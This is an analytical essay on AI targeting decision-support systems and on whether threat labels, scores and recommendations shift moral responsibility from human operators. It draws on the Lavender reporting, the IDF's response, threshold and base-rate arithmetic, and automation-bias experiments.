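# Human responsibility when AI labels people as threats: giving information versus classifying targets

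## What a targeting decision-support system shows its operator

A targeting decision-support system is software that helps military personnel decide whom or what to attack. It collects and sorts information and displays the result, but a person must release the weapon or order its release. Wood, Robbins and colleagues, in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), date decision-support software to the 1970s, when it used elaborate decision trees. Many current systems use machine learning, in which developers train the software on large sets of examples instead of writing out its rules.

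Targeting decision-support systems differ in what they show their operators. Some show sensor data (images, tracks, signals or measurements) with no judgement about who or what the data depict. Others attach a threat label, which puts a person or object in a class such as "hostile" or "combatant", and some add a stated probability that the label is correct. Others recommend attacking or holding fire. In all of these cases a person still makes the decision to kill, but it is much less clear whether the kind of output that person saw matters morally.

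Armed forces already use such outputs on a large scale. According to a commentary in the defence journal War on the Rocks, the Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Palantir built Maven, which runs Anthropic's language model Claude. From the widely cited rate of a thousand strikes in twenty-four hours, the commentary calculates about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure assumes the decisions were made one after another, and teams working in parallel would have had longer for each. Even so, it suggests how little time a person may have to examine the basis for what the screen displays.

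### How forces find, approve and attack a target

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several doctrines into four phases. Commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. The phases overlap and lead back to earlier ones, and a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

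The pace of targeting depends on whether the force knows about the target in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes "deliberate" targeting as planning that usually looks 72 to 96 hours ahead. Staff nominate and list targets, match weapons to them and, where collateral damage is a concern, estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. A building under watch may become a target only when a particular person enters it. The force uses "dynamic" targeting when a possible target appears during the current day's operations, after the orders have gone out.

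Air forces describe dynamic targeting as six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Someone detects a possible target, establishes what and where it is, keeps it in view, chooses a weapon and gets approval, attacks, and checks the effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by the Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. The sequence can be very fast. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts how someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about two in the afternoon one day in April 2003. A bomber changed course at 2:48, and by three o'clock the strike had left a crater.

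In British doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, approving a strike involves a legal adviser, who considers whether it would comply with international law, and a policy adviser, who considers whether the force should carry it out. Both usually work from an identification that someone has already made. If that identification is wrong, even careful advice can rest on a false description of the person.

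### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022), the weapon triggers a strike itself when information from its sensors fits a generalised "target profile". The person who activates it has approved a type of target in advance, whereas a person using decision support approves the particular attack.

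A decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can share nearly all of their software. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* says that the same target-recognition program could steer a weapon or only advise a soldier. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In its manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator engages it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system also engages the target. Changing the mode turns one technology into the other, although the system may identify an enemy missile in the same way in both.

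If an autonomous weapon produces a false positive by labelling a civilian a combatant, it will attack that civilian unless something prevents it. With decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun explain, the same mistake causes harm only if a person both accepts the output and acts on it. That person is therefore the safeguard, and the output is a large part of the information they have for judging whether the label is right. In a later submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepts that soldiers may use such tools and that well-designed ones may reduce harm to civilians, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination.

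In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country. But the survey treats lethal decision support as a single category. Wood and colleagues divide it into systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets, because the two raise different problems. An example helps show where one gradually becomes the other.

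### A man on a roof

In an invented case, a drone films a man on the roof of a house at dusk, in a town where there is fighting. He is carrying a long, thin object that could be a rifle or a length of pipe for the water tank. An operator with the authority to order an attack watches the feed. The versions of this case differ only in what the operator's screen shows.

| On the screen | What the system has added | What the operator still has to judge |
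|---|---|---|
| The raw video | No judgement about the man | Whether anyone in the picture matters, what the object is, who the man is, and whether to attack |
| The video with the man outlined | A signal that this figure deserves attention | What the object is, who the man is, and whether to attack |
| "Hostile" | A classification of the man | Whether to believe the label, and whether anything speaks against an attack on a hostile person here |
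| "Hostile, 87%" | The classification and a stated probability | What the number means, whether it is high enough, and whether anything else speaks against an attack |
| "Attack recommended" | A proposal for action | Whether to accept the proposal |

Even the raw video involves some selection, since somebody pointed the camera at this roof and not the next one. The outline adds to that selection by drawing the operator's eye to the man and perhaps away from a child in the stairwell, whom the software has not outlined. The outline doesn't indicate whether the man is dangerous, as long as its colour has no meaning. If the system outlines some people in white and others in red, the red outline is a threat label even if the word "threat" never appears on the screen.

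"Hostile" may mean that the object is a weapon, that the man belongs to the enemy's forces, or that he is about to shoot at someone. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a man may carry a rifle up to his roof to guard his own house. An operator who sees only the word cannot tell which of these judgements the software's output is based on, so to check the label she has to go back to the video and assess each one from scratch. The 87% gives her more information, but she would need to know what it measures and how accurate such scores have been.

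The operator formally keeps the whole decision, because she can always decline the recommendation. But the recommendation also covers questions that never appear on the screen, such as who is in the rooms below and whether waiting ten minutes would settle the question of the pipe. Unless she reopens these questions herself, she can only choose whether to accept the recommendation.

### The five outputs and the four stages of automation

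Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has a standard way to sort such outputs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages at which a machine can take over work from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on that decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) applies the model to military command and uses the American missile-defence system THAAD as an illustration. THAAD automates the first three stages to a fairly high level but leaves a human in control of executing a specific action.

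Most of the outputs in the roof case are easy to place. The raw video belongs to acquiring information. The outline falls between acquiring and analysing, because the software has to work out which pixels make up a person, but the result is mainly used to direct the operator's attention. "Attack recommended" belongs to selecting a decision. None of the five outputs reaches the acting stage, as an autonomous weapon would.

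A label such as "hostile", with or without a score, is analysis in form, because it describes a person and names no action. In effect, it can settle most of the decision. If the operator's rules allow her to attack hostile persons and she sees nobody else nearby, she has little left to decide once she accepts the label. The label also reflects a choice of values, because someone had to set the decision threshold, the score above which the system applies the word. Lowering the threshold identifies more fighters but puts more civilians at risk. Whoever set it made part of the operator's decision for her, possibly months earlier.

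According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, a system that helps with information rather than decisions typically does not assign values to the possible courses of action, and it does not hide the raw data. Whether a threat label meets the second test depends on how it is displayed. A label over live video leaves the raw data visible, but a red dot marked "hostile" on a map hides any evidence against the label. The first test is harder to apply, because the word "hostile" ranks no options but may well make an otherwise forbidden attack permissible under a soldier's rules. Their paper describes an earlier air-defence experiment in which a machine gave some participants a recommendation about a target's identification. It classifies that advice as decision automation, although identifying something sounds like analysis.

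Other schemes have the same problem. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish outputs that describe, predict or prescribe, and they count nominating targets as prescribing. But two printouts could list the same forty names, one under the heading "persons assessed as hostile" and the other under "nominated targets". The first heading describes and the second prescribes, yet a staff officer might handle both lists the same way. Anyone who divides systems into those that inform and those that recommend, as Woodcock does, also has to decide which category a label like "hostile" belongs in.

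A label does not always amount to a decision. War on the Rocks gives the hypothetical case of an enemy commander whom intelligence has correctly identified and whom the force could lawfully strike, but who is in secret ceasefire talks. The label is correct, but the hardest question, whether to strike him, is still open. How much a label settles depends on how much deliberation follows it. There is often a good deal when a strike is planned for the end of the week, and very little when a man on a roof may be gone in a minute.

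### Control, knowledge and three separate questions

Suppose the operator orders the attack and the object turns out to have been a pipe. Philosophers usually check two conditions to decide whether she is morally responsible for the man's death. The control condition requires that she could have held fire and that doing so would have changed the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing or should have known. "Should have known" is included because people could otherwise escape responsibility by not looking. Most people would excuse a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a vial that the pharmacy mislabelled, because she has control but lacks knowledge. They would be slower to excuse her if the liquid was plainly the wrong colour.

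Software can weaken either condition. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversee automated systems, concerns control. Participants saw six possible actions, either all available or with all but four, two or one greyed out as unsafe by a simulated AI. The paper argues that such restrictions can improve safety but also weaken the causal link between what the overseer does and what happens, and with it the overseer's responsibility. With a threat label, the operator on the roof case can still do everything she could do with the raw video, so the label bears more directly on what she knows or could fairly be expected to find out. Jungherr and colleagues express both conditions in practical terms: a person formally "in the loop" must be able to understand the system, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

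The five screens raise three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the output changes what the operator does. Experiments can test this, including whether operators show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. The second is whether the output changes what is permissible, so that an attack that would be wrong based on the video alone could become justified once the word "hostile" appears beside the man. The third is whether the output changes who is responsible for his death, and whether some of the responsibility moves from the operator to her commander, or to the people who built the system and set its threshold.

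Whether a label changes how often operators fire, how much blame they deserve, and whether their attacks are wrong are separate questions. If operators fired as often with the label as without it, the label might still affect how much blame each of them deserved. If the label made them fire twice as often, the additional attacks would not necessarily be wrong, since the additional targets might all have been combatants whom the operators would otherwise have missed.

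## How a person comes to be labelled hostile

Many people helped put the word "hostile" beside the man on the roof, though probably none of them had him in mind. Someone decided which people the force may attack. Others chose the signs used to identify members of that group, gathered examples, trained a model on them and set the decision threshold.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides this process into stages to find where an attacker could prevent mistakes. In legal qualification, the attacker decides which people or objects it may lawfully attack. In classification, it chooses a method and a set of features, then uses them to sort individuals into targets and non-targets. In identification and location, it finds the people it has classified as targets.

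Older targeting procedures rarely need both of the later stages for the same person. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform classifies and locates him at the same moment, and a team hunting one named commander only has to identify him. But software that searches the records of a whole population produces names first, and someone then has to find those people. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, even if the other stages were done well.

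### Friend, neutral, unknown, suspect, hostile

Air and naval forces sorted contacts into classes long before machine learning. A radar operator sees a moving contact, called a "track", and the crew gives it an identity such as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. A correctly coded reply from an aircraft's transponder is good evidence that the aircraft is a friend. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since it could also be an airliner or a friend with broken equipment. "Unknown" means the crew has evaluated the evidence but cannot identify the track. "Suspect" means the track's behaviour, origin or type suggests an enemy, and "hostile" means the crew has enough evidence to treat it as one.

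This scheme lets a crew keep a track at "unknown" or "suspect" while it looks for more evidence. A single threshold on a score has no intermediate categories, so one person can get the label and another no label on almost identical evidence.

Calling a track hostile also doesn't necessarily give anyone permission to fire, since a force's rules of engagement may demand more. In wars against armed groups, however, the label can itself give that permission. Wolf describes the practice of declaring members of a group hostile, after which soldiers may use deadly force against anyone they positively identify as a member.

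### Features, examples and scores

Once a force has decided whom it may attack, it needs a way to recognise them. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target from "proxy" features that tend to accompany those features. If people are lawful targets because they carry munitions for an armed group, software that detects them carrying munitions is detecting the feature that makes them targets. A uniform is a proxy because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the enemy's forces, and the uniform is only a very good sign that they do.

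Many armed groups wear no uniform, so developers combine weaker signs, which can together produce a high score even if each is little evidence on its own. Suppose that 2% of the men in a town are combatants and that each of several signs is three times as common among combatants as among civilians. A man with one sign has about a 6% chance of being a combatant. With three signs the chance is 36%, and with five it is 83%.

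The calculation only works if the signs are independent of one another within each group. A family that flees bombing may change phones and addresses in the same week, and both changes are treated as suspicious. A model that counts them as separate evidence counts one event twice. A trained model can learn such connections if its examples include enough displaced civilians.

The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal. Developers usually supply records of people whom analysts have already judged to be combatants, and the software finds what distinguishes them. Wolf gives the example of training data in which most combatants belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The model may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a combatant, and then tend to flag civilians in places where everyone belongs to the first group. Examples of people who are *not* targets are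 also easy to neglect. After the 2021 fighting in Gaza, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that an Israeli system called the Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings and other structures, had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the material that analysts had examined and rejected.

The trained model then gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide which score is high enough. Wolf imagines a rule that flags only people who show every sign. Of those flagged, 1 in 100 is a civilian, but the rule misses half of the real targets. Lowering the threshold to 90% of the signs catches more targets and more civilians.

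### The base rate and the threshold

The effect of a threshold also depends on the base rate, the share of combatants among everyone the system assesses. A system might assess 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are combatants. At one threshold, it flags 90% of the combatants (1,800 men) and 5% of the civilians (4,900 men), so most of the men flagged are civilians. At a stricter threshold, it flags 70% of the combatants (1,400 men) and 0.5% of the civilians (490 men), so about a quarter of the men flagged are civilians.

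| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold | Men whom only the looser threshold flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Civilians flagged | 4,900 | 490 | 4,410 |
| Combatants missed | 200 | 600 | |
| Share of flagged men who are combatants | 27% | 74% | 8% |

The last column matters most when a force considers lowering its threshold. The men the force would add to the list are much less likely to be combatants than those already on it, because their scores are lower. In this example, lowering the threshold adds 400 combatants and 4,410 civilians to the list, or about eleven civilians for each combatant.

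A different base rate can change these figures even if the software stays the same. If 20,000 of the 100,000 men were combatants, the looser threshold would flag 18,000 combatants and 4,000 civilians, and 82% of the labels would be right. If only 500 were combatants, about 8% of the labels would be right. A force that tests a system on a fighters' stronghold and then uses it on an ordinary town should expect a much larger share of its labels to be wrong.

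A reported error rate is also easy to misread. "Five per cent false positives" can mean that the system flags 5% of all civilians, or that 5% of the people it flags are civilians. Wolf's article uses "rate of false positives" in both senses. At the looser threshold in the example here, the system flags 5% of all civilians, but 73% of the people it flags are civilians.

### Lavender as its users described it

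The most detailed public account of such a system in use is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand involvement with AI that generated targets. They said the system, Lavender, helped the Israeli military find members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Wolf uses this account to illustrate his stages without vouching for it, and it shows where people made the choices.

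The process began with a human decision about whom to attack. In earlier wars, the sources said, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives, whom staff investigated one at a time. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it extended the term to every operative in Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Intelligence staff could not investigate that many people individually, so the army turned to software.

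Developers trained Lavender on data about known operatives, and it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Abraham does not list all the features it used. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. People would choose the first features, and the software would later find others on its own.

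One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected that it used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in its examples. If he is right, the training data partly undid the decision about whom to attack, because the policy covered the military wing and the examples described a wider group that included people with civilian jobs.

Officers also changed the threshold. "B.", a senior officer, said that they were under constant pressure from above to produce more targets, and that on days without enough they attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak, Lavender flagged 37,000 people, but the number depended on where officers set the threshold, and at times the system also flagged police officers and civil defence personnel, as one would expect from the last column of the table.

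About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check can catch women flagged by mistake but not civilian men, so in the example of 100,000 men it would remove none of the 4,900 civilians.

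### What the 90% does and doesn't cover

If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were wrongly flagged. Those errors amount to fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, but one in ten of the people on the list. Only the second rate measures how likely the label in front of an officer is to be wrong.

The 90% figure probably did not hold throughout, because it applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. When officers later lowered the threshold, they added people with lower scores, among whom mistakes were probably more common. The sample size is a smaller concern, since even 300 randomly chosen people would usually give a figure within three or four percentage points of the true one.

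It also isn't clear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government would be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. If the staff counted such people as correct, more than 10% of the people on the list were not combatants, even at the original threshold.

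The sample may also have missed errors at Wolf's last stage. Once Lavender had flagged someone, tracking software, including a system called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when he appeared to have entered his home. B. said that the army commonly made the mistake of bombing a son, a brother or a stranger to whom the target had given his phone. The label might still have been correct for the phone's former owner. If 90% of labels were right, the tracking found the right man 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, only about 81% of attacks would be aimed at the intended kind of person.

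People made choices at this stage too. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision, and he said such decisions were not made at high levels.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military gives a different account. In a statement from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says the claim that its systems autonomously select targets is completely false. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence and connects data about members of armed groups. According to the statement, appearing in the database is not enough to make someone a target. A trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational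 commander decides whether to strike. In its reply to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its findings, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

Some of the IDF's account is compatible with what the officers said. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, whereas the officers describe what people did, and a rule can demand independent examination even if officers check for only 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent and raises the question of what happens after the machine first processes the data. In the older terms of air defence, a person with a high score is a "suspect" whom an analyst should investigate under the IDF's account, while Abraham's sources describe officers treating that person as "hostile".

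The denial that the IDF uses prediction is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Abraham quotes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who led Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. He may have had a different system in mind, but he was plainly describing prediction.

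A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, supported the existence of the score. Three people familiar with Israel's systems said that Lavender estimated how likely each person was to belong to a militant group. The Post's account of human checks was more mixed than Abraham's. Vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, but the IDF cut this to one when the war began. One person said that soldiers sometimes skipped the checks entirely, and another said that at certain times they only had to confirm that the target was male.

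The old rule's advantage lay in the kind of evidence it required, as well as in requiring two pieces of it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, recommends corroborating a model's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. But if phone contacts have already raised a man's score, finding the same contacts again adds nothing. An informant who knows the man can supply evidence that didn't go into the score.

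The Post also reported that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew which it was. This makes it less reassuring that a commander takes the final decision, because a commander who doesn't know that a label came from a model has no particular reason to ask about its threshold or error rate.

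Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

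*Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, is an openly partisan summary of Ben Daniel's article. It adds the claim that the army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. If that is true, the records cannot show how often the labels were wrong, and using them as new training examples would feed the old mistakes back into the model.

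How the IDF used Lavender, and for how long, remains disputed, even among Abraham's sources. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, while others said that approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks in, and its widest use later still. The public also does not know how many of the 37,000 people the IDF attacked, or how many of those were civilians. The evidence for a scoring system with an adjustable threshold is fairly strong, since it comes from two separate investigations and fits an Israeli officer's lecture. The evidence that officers routinely spent 20 seconds on each target is weaker, because it rests mainly on B.'s testimony about his own work early in the war, though the Post's sources also describe very limited checks.

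### How software shapes sensor data

Even unlabelled video involves some selection, because somebody chose where to point the camera. Cameras record far more than anyone can watch, and software can do much of the selecting. Internal IDF documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe one system on Israeli drones whose ten cameras cover up to 80 square kilometres. Another system, Server in the Sky, runs on the drone itself. It detects and classifies possible targets and determines whether to pass the information on to commanders or troops. Such a detector has its own threshold, and an operator on the ground may never see what falls below it.

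Forces also shorten the intelligence they pass on. An Israeli officer, "Maj A", told Janes, the defence publisher, that intelligence would reach company commanders "after being reduced" so that they saw only what they needed. This spares them irrelevant material, but someone has to judge in advance what they need. The same problem arises with intercepted conversations. The Post reported that Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that the software could not tell such calls from conversations about fruit. An analyst who receives only the calls containing the suspicious word hears real recordings, but the selection may already suggest that the speakers are dangerous.

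Similar choices could affect what an operator sees of the man on the roof. Suppose the software detects a long object and crops the video closely around him, leaving out the water tank a few metres away. Everything the operator sees is real, but she has lost the best clue that the object is a pipe. Or suppose the software ranks two hundred clips by how likely each is to show a weapon, and she only has time to watch the top ten. If she knows how the ranking works, she will read a clip's place at the top much as she would read the word "suspect". If she doesn't, she may take the ten clips for an ordinary sample of the town and conclude that armed men are everywhere.

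## How operators respond to data, labels and recommendations

When the software labels the man on the roof "hostile," the operator has to decide how far to trust the label. Automation bias leads people to trust such outputs too much, and psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, for example if the operator fired because of the label although the video showed a pipe. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, for example if she overlooked the child in the stairwell because the software had outlined only the man.

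People don't always know how they will react to an automated system. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would not. So an officer's assurance that she always checks the label is weak evidence that she does.

People rely too much on a machine's answer partly because checking it takes effort, which they tend to avoid. Many also believe that the machine analyses the evidence better than they can. This belief is sometimes correct, so a good record can make over-reliance worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

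Operators also adjust to the mistakes that a decision threshold produces. They become less willing to act on a system's flags if it flags many people wrongly, and less willing to assume that an unflagged person is harmless if it misses many fighters. But they can only adjust to mistakes they find out about. A factory worker soon learns that a fire alarm was false, whereas an intelligence officer may never learn who was in a house that the force bombed.

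### Labels compared with recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990) tested whether the kind of output matters when an aid is wrong. They divided 32 people into four groups and gave them an aircraft-identification task. One group received status information from the aid, another received recommendations, and a third received both. When the aid was wrong, the people with only status information did best.

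The people who did best in this experiment had received a label, because "status" meant the aircraft's identity. The result therefore doesn't show that people do better with data than with labels. In the roof case, the equivalent comparison is between "Hostile" and "Attack recommended", and the experiment doesn't show how either compares with the raw video. The experiment was also small, averaging eight people per group, but its result is plausible. Someone told only an aircraft's supposed identity still has to work out what to do about it, and may notice a mistake while doing so.

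Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulated command task in which 18 people matched friendly units with enemy targets. One aid organised relevant information, such as the distances between units. Three others ranked or selected possible attacks. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. At 80%, when people had more reason to trust the aid, a wrong output reduced accuracy more if the aid proposed decisions than if it only organised information. At 60%, wrong outputs reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid, and the information aid no longer had an advantage.

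In this simulation, however, participants already knew which units were enemies and only had to decide which one to attack and with what. Rovira and colleagues compared organised data with recommendations, but all participants had the threat labels. Both experiments suggest that a wrong recommendation does more damage than wrong information, but they don't show what happens when a label replaces an operator's own judgement about who someone is.

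### Where failure becomes more costly

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for a broader pattern in 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They used the four stages described earlier: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. They counted automation as greater if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one thing rises or falls with another.

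More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (a correlation of 0.51) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). Both correlations were much stronger (0.68 and −0.90) in six experiments comparing automation that only gathered and analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that the risk rises most when automation goes from analysing information to helping select an action. They suggest that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation and can take over more easily.

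A threat label counts as analysis, so it falls on the safer side of this boundary. But the evidence for the boundary is thinner than the figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Manzey had worked on both. Crocoll and Coury's experiment and Rovira's are among the six but contributed nothing to the −0.90 figure.

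"Breakdown" also meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A wrong label is harder to notice, because the system keeps running and the screen looks the same as when the label is right. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice under a separate measure, situation awareness, which had a weaker overall correlation with automation (−0.29). The suggested benefit of choosing one's own actions also depends on having a choice, and an operator who has accepted the label "hostile" may no longer have one.

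### Random advice about whom to kill

More recent experiments have tested how people respond when a machine contradicts them about who is an enemy. Participants played drone operators in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

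A robot then gave its own answer. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
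|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's answers were closer to threat labels than to the recommendations mentioned in the paper's title, because the robot classified the people at a site as enemies or civilians. Some versions also commented on the participant's choices. One version in the second experiment gave no spoken reactions and showed its classification in a text box, as a targeting screen might. Participants still reversed 65.1% of their identifications when it disagreed, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid, so the label alone seems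 to have produced most of the effect.

People who changed their answer after a disagreement were often unsure to begin with. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged about 49 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. Their average rating was still about 48 after the change, so changing the answer did not make them more confident. An operator who behaves the same way might fire because of a label while aware that she doesn't know who the target is.

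Participants were less likely to defer to the robot when they had identified civilians and it said "enemy" than when they had identified enemies and it said "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist unreliable advice to harm someone more than unreliable advice to hold back. This is mildly reassuring about false positives, but no one could die in the simulation. An operator who expects an enemy to shoot at her own side may also see holding fire as the more dangerous mistake.

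The percentages don't predict how often a trained operator would follow a wrong label. The task tested memory for symbols that participants couldn't check again once they had disappeared, whereas an operator with live video can take another look at the pipe. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real threat detection, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

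The experiments also had no group that worked from the images alone throughout, so the results cannot show how many people would have changed their minds if they had simply had a second chance to answer. Participants never learned whether earlier answers had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves and had little opportunity to discover otherwise, so deferring to it was understandable, though mistaken.

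### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task to test how experience with AI affects reliance on it. People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate their competence.

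If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them rely on it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of experience, so other differences between participants may explain part of the result. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the AI knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively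 tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was correct.

The cadets changed their identifications a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper's summary table gives rates of 14% and 23%, and its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar in both. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost alike. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group.

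Kahn and colleagues see this as some evidence that military education helps people trust AI to the right degree, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have more reason to take advice than people who can. The civilians were also surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more familiar in between.

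The experiment is still valuable because military participants are rare in this research. But cadets are not experienced targeting officers, and an aircraft in a picture can be identified by comparing features such as its wing shape with a chart, while the man on the roof has no comparable features to check.

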